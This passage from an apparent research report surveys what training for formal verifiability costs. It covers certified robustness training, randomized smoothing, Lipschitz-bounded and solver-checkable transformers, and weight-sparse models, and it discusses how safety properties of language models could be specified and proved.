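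*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024), the paper behind the benchmark, gives separate results for a six-layer convolutional network. Its method encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope during training and adjusts the weights to shrink the zonotope towards its centre. The paper compares this method with interval training, SABR and TRADES (a form of adversarial training that uses attacks but no bounds). In the table, "quickly proved" means a single pass of zonotopes was enough for the proof.

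| Training method | CIFAR-10 (2/255): correct | Withstood attack | Quickly proved | MNIST (0.1): correct | Quickly proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.0% | 67.4% | 0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Intervals | 46.5% | 42.1% | 36.8% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| SABR | 54.2% | 48.0% | 40.0% | 97.9% | 92.8% |
| Set-based | 63.9% | 55.2% | 37.8% | 98.8% | 95.9% |

Compared with TRADES, training for provability lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points and produced proofs for nearly all the images. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 19 to 36 points and produced proofs for fewer than half the images. The architecture was the same throughout, so training caused these differences. TRADES usually lowers accuracy somewhat too, so the loss relative to ordinary training is probably larger.

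The zeros for TRADES result from loose bounds and do not show that the network is fragile. About two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 images withstood an attack, and branch and bound might prove some of them robust. On MNIST, the enclosure of the TRADES network's outputs measured 276 on average, compared with 1.85 for the set-based network. Yet the TRADES network had by far the smallest Lipschitz constant of the four, so a network can be comparatively insensitive to changes in its inputs and still be hard to verify.

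The interval-trained network's 46.5% is a poor result for that method. Kaulen and colleagues trained a seven-layer network with intervals at the same radius, after a long search for good settings, and reached 71.4% standard and 55.5% certified accuracy. The choice of settings can therefore explain much of the accuracy that any one experiment appears to lose to provability.

Developers can also train for fewer unstable neurons instead of tighter output bounds. Kai Xiao and colleagues did this in 2018 by adding a penalty for each ReLU,

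−tanh(1 + l × u),

where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on its input, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the bounds are −2 and 2, the ReLU is unstable and the penalty is about 1. If they are 0.4 and 1.2, it is always on and the penalty is −0.9. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* reports that making the weights sparse was enough to turn intractable verification problems into tractable ones, and that the stability penalty then made verification 4 to 13 times faster. The CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 had 61% standard and 46% certified accuracy. The contest's standard-width network exceeds both figures by at least 20 points, so later methods improved provability and accuracy together.

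### A conflicting result

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) found in *Veriphi* that interval training helped verification on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, their verifier verified 75% of images for the interval-trained network, 60% for an adversarially trained one and none for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.008 (about 2/255), it verified 58% for the adversarially trained network and none for the other two. They suggest that interval errors accumulate with the number of inputs, and CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many as MNIST images, but they also say that the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images could be the cause.

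The comparison has several weaknesses. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was trained on input changes of up to 8/255 and the interval-trained one on changes of up to 2/255, so they differed in more than training method. Both networks were also small, with about 191,000 parameters, and had an unusual recursive design without convolutions or batch normalisation.

Some of the figures are hard to accept as certified accuracy. For the interval-trained MNIST network, the share of proved images rises from 18% at ε = 0.01 to 78% at ε = 0.08. The share should never rise with the radius, because a proof for a larger neighbourhood also covers the smaller one inside it, and random samples of 512 images differ far too little to explain the increase. On CIFAR-10, the verifier proved 94% of images for the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.001, which is higher than the standard accuracy of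 the much larger contest networks. The percentages may leave out images that the network misclassified.

Kaulen and colleagues used interval training to certify more than 55% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, so the method can work on this data set. The *Veriphi* experiment is better seen as evidence that the method's results depend heavily on the architecture and training schedule.

### Larger networks, more data and more computation

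Frontier models improved mainly through scale, so it matters whether scale also reduces the accuracy lost by training for provability. In the contest's networks, extra width raised standard accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. But it lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.8 points at 2/255 and by 0.9 at 8/255, and raised it by 0.5 on TinyImageNet. The time limit explains some of the loss at 2/255, where the wide network had more than twice as many timeouts.

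Kaulen and colleagues also compared networks of different widths and depths on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Wide seven-layer networks gave many of the best trade-offs, but networks of standard width made up more than half of the best ones trained with SABR, and five-layer networks were occasionally among the best. The limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured the smaller networks.

Using more computation to choose the settings has improved both standard and certified accuracy at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and data set. On TinyImageNet, this raised MTL-IBP's standard accuracy from the originally published 37.6% to 39.8%, and its certified accuracy from 26.1% to 30.5%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an older method that combines intervals with CROWN bounds improved from 71.5% to 76.8% in standard accuracy and from 54.0% to 59.9% in certified accuracy.

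Some of the reported progress came from comparing well-tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones. *CTBENCH* (2024), by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, found that the advantage of recent methods drops significantly when the older ones use equally good settings and the same verifier. Researchers also commonly choose settings based on results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate validation images instead, the trade-offs were worse for every method at a perturbation size of 2/255 and almost always at 8/255, so many published figures are probably too high.

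At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved since 2021, when Shi and colleagues' interval training reached 48.9% standard and 35.0% certified accuracy. The contest's best network in 2026 was eight points higher in standard accuracy but only half a point higher in certified accuracy. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), Thomas Altstidl and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy at this radius by 1.4 points by adding images from a generative model to the training data. Their network's architecture had a built-in Lipschitz bound.

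Scale has improved robustness as measured by attacks far more than robustness that can be proved. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues combined adversarial training with larger networks and many generated images. Their best network labelled 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under strong attacks at 8/255, about twice the certified accuracy of the contest's networks. A stronger attack could lower that figure, but the difference suggests that a network can be much more robust than current certified training allows.

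*Veriphi* includes one larger example, a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans the transport of aircraft parts. Deshmukh and colleagues perturbed the inputs of ten planning problems by 5%. They verified four and found counterexamples for the other six, taking 2.6 seconds on average. Bounds can therefore be useful at that size, but ten problems are little evidence of how the accuracy lost to provable training changes with scale.

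### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing does not require bounds on each layer, so it works with almost any classifier. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter set out its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common result.

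If f gives the winning class for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then g's answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

from the image. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, then Φ⁻¹(p) = 2 and R = 0.5.

Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the old and new clouds overlap. For a given p, the winning class loses the most votes if a flat boundary separates it from the other classes and the image moves straight towards that boundary. Even then, its share falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The guarantee therefore holds without any knowledge of f's architecture.

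This made certificates possible on full-size ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. Their classifier's standard accuracy was 67%, compared with about 76% for the same architecture without noise. A radius of 1 required more noise and reduced certified accuracy to 37% and standard accuracy to 57%. Later in 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy at 0.5 to 56% by training the smoothed classifier against attacks. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% by using an image-generation model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

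These radii measure Euclidean distance across the whole image, so they can't be compared with the radii in the tables above, which limit each colour value separately. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so changing all of them by one brightness step (1/255) moves it a Euclidean distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5. Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of images at that distance. A radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of a brightness step in every value at once, or of half the brightness range in a single value.

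The guarantee is statistical because nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong, so up to about ten in 10,000 certificates could be expected to fail. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on p is only 99.993%, which gives a radius of 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which lowers accuracy, or many more samples.

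The certificate also applies to g, not to the original network f, so a user who runs f once on a clean image has no guarantee about its answer. Getting the guarantee requires running f many times for every prediction. Because a system can draw only a finite number of samples, it may occasionally return a different class from g or have to abstain.

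## What would a language model built for proof have cost?

Researchers have measured the drawbacks of training for provability mostly on small image classifiers, and there is less evidence for language models. Several research groups have compared ordinary language models with ones built to be easier to bound, encode for a solver or take apart. The models they built are thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones. The resulting proofs cover either tiny input changes or only part of a model, so this work shows the drawbacks of making a model easier to verify, but not those of making it fully verifiable.

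### Limiting how far a change can spread

A Lipschitz bound K limits how much a model can amplify a change in its input, and it allows a proof with very little computation. The verifier computes K once from the weights and runs the model once to find the margin m by which the top token leads. An input change much smaller than m/K then cannot alter the top token.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 145 million parameters while enforcing a Lipschitz bound throughout. They measured changes by root mean square (RMS), the typical size of a vector's entries. After every training step, they adjusted the weight matrices so that none could stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor. Because ordinary attention has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs, they also limited the size of the token vectors, scaled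 the attention scores down more than usual, and removed layer normalisation.

They also changed the residual connections. An ordinary connection computes x + block(x), which can double the bound at every block even if the block itself amplifies nothing. A weighted average avoids this. In a model with 24 blocks, it is

(23/24)x + (1/24)block(x).

If the block's own bound is B, this step multiplies the total bound by at most 1 + (B − 1)/24. With B = 1, the total never grows, no matter how deep the model is. With B = 25, it doubles at every block and reaches about 17 million after 24 blocks.

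The cap on the matrices controls the trade-off between the bound and performance. The baseline in the table is a heavily tuned entry from a contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible. "Largest value" is the largest number that appeared inside the network on a test batch.

| Model | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Loss | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
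| Baseline | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Cap of 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Cap of 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Cap of 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

The model had a perplexity of about 156 with a bound of 10, compared with 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline required a looser cap and four times as much training text, and the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

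A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to certify anything useful. If the top token's score leads the runner-up's by 10, making it 22,000 times as probable, dividing 10 by 10²⁶⁴ gives a guaranteed radius of 10⁻²⁶³. This radius is optimistic, because the bound limits the root-mean-square change over some 50,000 scores. If the change falls entirely on the two leading scores, the radius shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁶. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so in that format the guarantee covers only the original input.

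The model with a bound of 10 does better. A lead of 1 is safe against changes of about 0.1 on the favourable reading and 0.0003 on the strict one, where the token vectors themselves have an RMS of at most 1. But this model predicts the next token correctly only about half as often as the baseline.

The figure of 10²⁶⁴ probably reflects the method of calculation more than the model's behavior. Spread evenly over 24 blocks, it would correspond to an amplification of 10¹¹ per block. The calculation multiplies the worst cases of successive layers, as if each layer produced exactly the change that the next one amplifies most. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no value inside the model exceeded 160, and Newhouse and colleagues infer that the model operates far from the worst case. This evidence is indirect, since a network with small internal values can still react strongly to one particular change.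 Newhouse and colleagues left existing, tighter methods of computing Lipschitz bounds to future work.

In small networks, a low bound on sensitivity reduced performance little or not at all. A transformer with a bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare's plays, reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. Two small image classifiers, trained with different algorithms that restrained the weights differently, both had 45% accuracy, but their bounds were 15.2 and 7,619. So ordinary networks are sensitive partly because of how developers train them, and removing that part of the sensitivity need not reduce accuracy.

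Theory also gives some encouragement. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed layers that cannot amplify a change to the token being processed. With a single number x as input, their feed-forward layer is

x − τw · ReLU(wx + b).

The layer's slope is 1 when the ReLU is off and 1 − τw² when it is on. If τ is between 0 and 2/w², the slope stays between −1 and 1, and so does the slope of a stack of such layers. Their attention layer follows the same principle. They proved that transformers made of these layers can approximate, as closely as desired, any function that doesn't amplify changes to this token and responds to changes in the surrounding text at a limited rate.

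The theorem doesn't establish how large the transformer must be, or whether good next-token prediction is such a function. Inserting "not" into a sentence can reverse the best continuation, so a language model must react strongly to some changes. A global Lipschitz bound limits its reaction to every change, including these. A bound that holds only near a given text would fit the task better, but computing one again involves the difficulties of bounding attention.

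### Building from parts that a solver can represent

A designer can also replace the components that a solver cannot encode, instead of limiting sensitivity. Somani did this in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) with a model the size of GPT-2 small. The solver determines whether a set of equations, inequalities and logical conditions has a solution, and it works best when every function consists of straight pieces.

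He replaced softmax with sparsemax, GELU with LeakyReLU (which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero), and layer normalisation with BandNorm, a substitute he built from straight pieces. For three tokens with scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives attention shares of 57%, 35% and 8%, whereas sparsemax gives 75%, 25% and 0%. As long as only the first two tokens have non-zero shares, the first token's share is (s₁ − s₂ + 1)/2, where s₁ and s₂ are their scores.

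Somani trained each version on the same collection of web text and compared it with his own GPT-2 baseline.

| Version | Loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.134 | |
| Sparsemax | 3.197 | 6.5% |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 | 6.5% |
| BandNorm | 3.318 | 20% |
| Sparsemax, LeakyReLU and BandNorm | 3.330 | 22% |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, normalisation removed after training | 3.206 | 7.4% |

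All the versions trained stably. Using LeakyReLU did not measurably worsen performance, which agrees with Shazeer's finding that GELU did no better than ReLU. Replacing normalisation during training worsened performance substantially, but removing it from a trained model had little effect. Somani took a trained model with ordinary layer normalisation and, over another 5,000 training steps, gradually replaced the varying divisor in each of its 25 normalisation layers with a fixed number. Dividing by a fixed number is linear, so he could then merge these layers into the neighbouring weights. The whole procedure raised the loss by only 0.009.

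Larger models work without layer normalisation too. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from every GPT-2 model, and the loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by 0.03. Normalisation thus seems to matter mainly for training, so a developer could train with it and deliver a model without it.

These changes left one obstacle, which was that attention multiplies queries by keys and attention shares by values. Somani could encode these products in a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, where he directly verified small circuits, the parts of a model that perform particular tasks. At the width of GPT-2, the products made direct encoding intractable even for a circuit.

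He solved this by replacing the attention pattern of selected heads with short programs. Each program selects the tokens a head reads using only their identities and positions, so the head needs no query-key product and is a linear function for any given prompt. In the small model, removing normalisation cut the number of logical statements per connection from about 113,000 to 66,000, and program heads cut it to 31,000.

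In the larger model, Somani verified a circuit that decides whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation. It consists of the token vectors, the first feed-forward layer and one program head. For 1,280 listed prompts, he proved that the circuit gives the same answer as a simple rule, that irrelevant changes to the text don't affect this answer, and that the circuit needs each of its three connections for at least some prompts. The fourth property is robustness to changes in the vector from which the model computes its final scores. If every entry of this vector can move by ε, the lead of the correct quotation mark can shrink by at most

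ε × (|d₁| + |d₂| + … ),

where the dᵢ are the differences between the two marks' output weights. Dividing the lead by the sum in brackets gives the exact radius, which was at least 0.015 for every prompt. All four proofs together took 67 seconds.

The robustness result is weaker than it may sound, because the change enters after all the non-linear layers. The other three properties cover a finite list of prompts, which a computer could also check by running the circuit on each one. A prompt outside the list already gave a counterexample. The proofs also concern the circuit with the rest of the model switched off. When Somani removed the two heads he had first selected for replacement, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has other ways of reaching the answer that the proofs don't cover.

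Much depends on the circuit being small. But on a closely related task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, Somani tried several sparse circuits, and each failed on at least one new prompt. The only circuit without errors used all 144 attention heads.

The model with program heads has a perplexity of 25.6, about 11% above the GPT-2 baseline. The same treatment would probably hurt a current model more, because it would also remove gated units or expert routing, which GPT-2 doesn't have.

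### Programs in place of weights

A designer could go further and replace the whole network with a program. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, work with C-RASP, a small programming language that theorists use to describe what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program reads a text from left to right, counts how often certain conditions have held so far, and compares the counts. The following four rules recognise correctly nested brackets:

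1. Count the opening brackets so far.
2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Record a violation wherever the second count exceeds the first.
4. Accept the text if it has no violations and the two counts are equal at the end.

The text "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but the third character causes a violation, so the program rejects it. We can also use the rules to prove claims about texts of every length. For example, the program never accepts a text that begins with a closing bracket, because that bracket is a violation that later characters cannot erase.

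Jiang and colleagues automate such proofs by translating the C-RASP program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that has powerful verification tools. These tools can check whether two programs accept the same texts, or whether one accepts every text the other accepts. No method can answer these questions for every C-RASP program, so the tools may sometimes run without reaching an answer.

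A search algorithm builds the programs from examples rather than from a trained transformer. It repeatedly makes small random changes to a candidate program and favours those that help the program correctly accept or reject texts. Learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds per benchmark, whereas training a GPT-2-style transformer on some of the same tasks could take several hours.

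For these tasks, the verifiable system was also quicker to build. But the tasks are artificial languages with exact rules, such as nested brackets or texts with more a's than b's. Predicting ordinary English requires knowledge of words, facts and styles that nobody can state in a few counting rules, and the benchmarks don't measure how well a C-RASP program could do it. The search also works by trying changes and keeping the good ones, so it lacks the main advantage of neural-network training, which is calculating how to adjust every weight at once.

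### The price of readable circuits

OpenAI researchers have estimated what it would take to reach a related goal, a language model whose internal computations people can follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every update. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

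They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. An early feed-forward layer detects the opening mark and its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Somani's circuit has the same broad structure. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike those of dense models.

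Sparsity should make some bounds tighter, although a readable circuit is not a proof. In GPT-2 small, the bound on an attention score had an average gap of 8εₓε_y because the score uses 64 products. The head in the quotation-mark circuit uses only one. If the model divides that product by 4, the usual factor for heads with 16 entries, the gap is εₓε_y/4, or 32 times smaller. The smaller gap applies only to the isolated circuit. The full model still has softmax attention and normalisation, and it adds a step at many points that keeps only the largest values, which can make outputs jump.

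A readable circuit can also show that a desired property is false. One circuit tracks how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the complete model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so no verifier could have proved that these models always close nested lists correctly.

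Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable capability, for both training and running. Their program still calculates an update for every weight, including those it then sets to zero, and many neurons end up unused. Better software could reduce some of this extra computation. But they think scattered non-zero weights place fundamental limits on efficiency, and that such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

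OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests avoiding the cost by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or by finding more efficient ways to train models for interpretability.

### From extra computation to years

A compute multiplier can be converted into a delay. Suppose a verifiable design needs M times as much training computation as an ordinary one to reach the same performance, and the computation in the largest training runs grows g times a year. The verifiable model then arrives t years later, where gᵗ = M, so

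t = log M / log g.

If the annual growth factor g is 4.5, a multiplier of 100 means a delay of log 100 / log 4.5 = 3.1 years, and a multiplier of 1,000 means a delay of 4.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption, and slower growth would lengthen the delay considerably.

| Multiplier | Growth of 4.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.3 years | 0.4 years | 0.7 years |
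| 4 | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 100 | 3.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 | 4.6 years | 6.3 years | 10.0 years |

The last two rows correspond to the weight-sparse models. The multiplier of 4 is the extra text that Newhouse and colleagues needed to match their baseline, although the guarantee was worthless. The multiplier of 1.6 is a rough conversion from the losses Somani reported. It assumes that loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the training computation. His model without normalisation had a loss 2.3% above the baseline, and closing that gap would take 1.023²⁰, or about 1.6, times the computation. With an exponent of 0.03 instead of 0.05, the multiplier would be 2.1.

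The most important assumption is that the multiplier stays the same as models grow. If it starts at 100 for a small model and doubles with every tenfold increase in computation, it reaches 6,400 for a model trained with a million times as much. At a growth rate of 4.5, the delay is then 5.8 years instead of 3.1. The evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that wider sparse models offered a better trade-off between capability and circuit size, but only within the small range they could train. In other experiments, Lipschitz bounds rose rapidly with depth unless the cap was 1, which suggests that the multiplier for a useful guarantee would grow with model size.

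The multiplier also depends on how much work has gone into each design. Newhouse and colleagues' baseline reached its loss with 0.7 billion tokens, whereas an earlier, less carefully tuned version had needed 8.9 billion. Their bounded model used 2.8 billion, four times as many as the baseline but less than a third as many as the earlier version. Many people had competed to improve the ordinary design, while the bounded one came from a single project. Years of similar effort might have reduced the number of tokens the bounded model needed.

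The calculation also assumes that more computation can close the gap. Nobody has shown this for the model with a bound of 10, so its loss of 18 percentage points can't be converted into years of delay. If only one developer accepted a multiplier of 100, it would stay about three years behind its competitors for as long as the growth continued, and the delay would lengthen if the growth slowed.

### Costs beyond training

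A verifiable model may also cost more to run. If an answer from a dense model costs one cent, an equally good answer from a weight-sparse model costs between $1 and $10 at the multipliers Gao and colleagues report. Cheaper processors would lower both prices but leave the ratio unchanged. For a company with many users, the running cost could be a greater obstacle than the training cost.

The other designs have no comparable handicap in principle. A Lipschitz-bounded transformer runs roughly the same calculations as an ordinary transformer of the same size. Its small internal values might suit lower-precision number formats, as Newhouse and colleagues suggest. Somani's model performs fewer operations after he merges the normalisation steps into the weights. But a model that needs more parameters to make up for its higher loss would be slower.

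| Design | Training | Performance | Running | Proof effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded | 4 times the text to match the baseline | 18 points less accuracy at a bound of 10 | Probably similar at equal size | Very small, but no useful guarantee at full accuracy |
| Solver-checkable | 5,000 extra steps to remove normalisation | 7% higher perplexity, 11% with program heads | Probably similar at equal size | 67 seconds for one circuit and 1,280 prompts |
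| C-RASP programs | Minutes for small tasks | Unknown for ordinary text | Very small for small tasks | At most 300 seconds per task, including learning |
| Weight-sparse | 100 to 1,000 times | Equal, at that price | 100 to 1,000 times | Unknown |

The least certain part of the estimate is the effort of the proof itself. Somani's 67 seconds depend on using a circuit with only three connections and verifying one prompt at a time, which takes about 0.04 seconds per prompt after some initial work. At that speed, covering the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts would take about 10³⁸ years. A proof about a large set of prompts would have to treat many of them together, which would bring back the products and case distinctions that the method avoids.

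A language model built for proof would also have required human labour, on top of the computation. Gao and colleagues spent about one working day on each of the three circuits they explained by hand, and Somani had to choose the task, the permitted answers and the list of prompts before he could prove anything. A frontier model performs an enormous number of tasks, and most of them have no rule as exact as the one for matching quotation marks.

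## What would anyone have proved about a frontier model?

A verifiable architecture is of little use without a specification, which consists of an input set X and an output condition ψ. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, engineers could write both in a few lines: ranges for five input numbers and an inequality for an output score. People want broader guarantees from a frontier model, such as "it does not help anyone cause serious harm", and have no agreed way to write that as a condition on text.

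Such a ψ would have to sort every possible answer into acceptable and unacceptable. But an explanation of which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed can keep one reader safe and help another hurt someone. Whether the answer contributes to harm depends on who asked and what they did next, and neither appears in the text. Choosing X is also difficult. If X contains only openly malicious requests, the proof doesn't cover someone who splits a dangerous project into twenty innocent-looking questions, but if it contains every request, ψ has to separate those questions from ordinary chemistry homework.

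A developer can make ψ precise by letting a program decide, for example by counting an answer as harmful if a classifier scores it above 0.5. The proof then inherits the classifier's mistakes. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that its guarantees are relative to the chosen checking program.

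### Synonyms and fairness

The first properties researchers stated for text resemble local robustness for images. The contest's safeNLP benchmark, for instance, tests whether a small classifier gives the same answer throughout a box of sentence vectors. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* applies the idea to a whole transformer, starting from the vectors of individual words.

The method first trains the word vectors so that related words, such as "man" and "woman", lie close together and unrelated words lie further apart. For each sentence, it then searches for the largest radius ε at which a verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same when every word's vector moves by up to ε. If all the related words lie within that radius, one proof covers every combination of substitutions. The share of sentences with such a proof is the model's fairness score.

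The researchers tested this on models that use census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The vectors for "male" and "female" differed by at most 0.0003 in any entry. A model with eight transformer blocks had a fairness score of 100%, and one with ten blocks scored 20%, although both had 88% accuracy. The paper treats the lower score as a sign that the deeper model is less fair and may need more training. But its verifier is incomplete, and bounds usually loosen with depth, so the deeper model may be just as fair but harder to verify.

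Even the perfect score covers only one meaning of fairness. A model that ignores gendered words can still disadvantage women through other entries in the record, such as occupation. The specification itself can also be wrong. A related experiment on toxic comments certified 75% of sentences for a three-block model, using a public list of "bad words" to define which words the model should treat alike. The examples of toxic terms include "gay", so a proof that a moderation system treats all these terms alike could certify a form of discrimination.

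### The probability of a bad answer

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) expresses properties as statements about probability, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. PCTL is a logic for statements such as "the probability that the text ever becomes biased is at most 1%". The user supplies a starting text, a maximum length and a program that turns any text into a number, for example by counting male and female terms.

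The method builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α, or until it has k of them. It combines the rest into a single dead end. A standard model checker then computes the exact probability of reaching a biased text within the tree. For Google's Gemma model, three tokens were enough on average to reach α = 0.9.

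The calculation is exact for the tree, but the tree leaves out much of what the model can write. If the kept tokens cover 90% of the probability at each step, the share of complete texts in the tree is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% after 10 tokens, and 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% after 20.

A result of zero for biased text would then leave 65% of ten-token continuations unchecked. Rare failures are also most likely to occur among the tokens the method discards.

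Wadhwa and colleagues handle this by treating the unexplored part as uncertainty. Their program, BEAVER, also grows a tree of continuations, always extending the most probable unfinished text. When a text is complete, a checking program decides whether it passes. Suppose the passing texts found so far have a total probability of 0.55 and the failing ones 0.20. The remaining 0.25 is unexplored, so the probability of a pass lies between 0.55 and 0.80. These bounds hold no matter when the program stops, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration reaches a given level of detail with fewer runs of the model.

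BEAVER works on models with up to 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the verification contest. It can handle models this large because it runs them on one prompt at a time and reads the next-token probabilities, without bounding the values inside the network. Attention and normalisation therefore cause it no difficulty. But each proof covers only one exact prompt, so it no longer applies if a comma is added.

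The experiments covered three properties. In the first, the answer must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. In the second, a completed line of code must not match a list of known insecure patterns. In the third, a toxicity classifier must score the text below 0.5. Answers could have at most 16 tokens for the first property and 32 for the others. Each model received 300 prompts per task, most of them designed to provoke failures. The table gives the results for two tasks, with "safe" meaning at least a 90% probability of passing and "risky" meaning less.

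| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. Across the five models, BEAVER certified only about 14% of cases as safe on each task, and a "safe" prompt can still produce a bad answer one time in ten. A developer who wanted a failure rate below one in a million would have to resolve 99.9999% of the probability. In the toxicity test, between 22% and 39% was unresolved on average when the program stopped. Wadhwa and colleagues name longer answers as the next step, but these would leave even more unresolved because their probability is spread over far more texts. The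 method is therefore much better at proving that a model is unsafe than that it is safe.

### Proofs about consequences

None of these properties covers what happens after somebody reads the text. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that proofs should cover consequences too. In his 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". Tegmark and Omohundro's main argument is that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and that a simple program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

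They give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. Under the safeguards they propose, the design software would produce only designs it could prove safe, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would refuse to run without a proof. Each machine would contain secure hardware that checks the proof before the machine acts.

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general version in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model W, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier. For a system that follows a policy π, the verifier might have to prove that

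P(harm | π, W) ≤ p,

where p is the highest acceptable risk. This would allow a specification to mention infections or deaths instead of words, provided that W predicts them correctly.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's authors, names two critiques as the most substantive: a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

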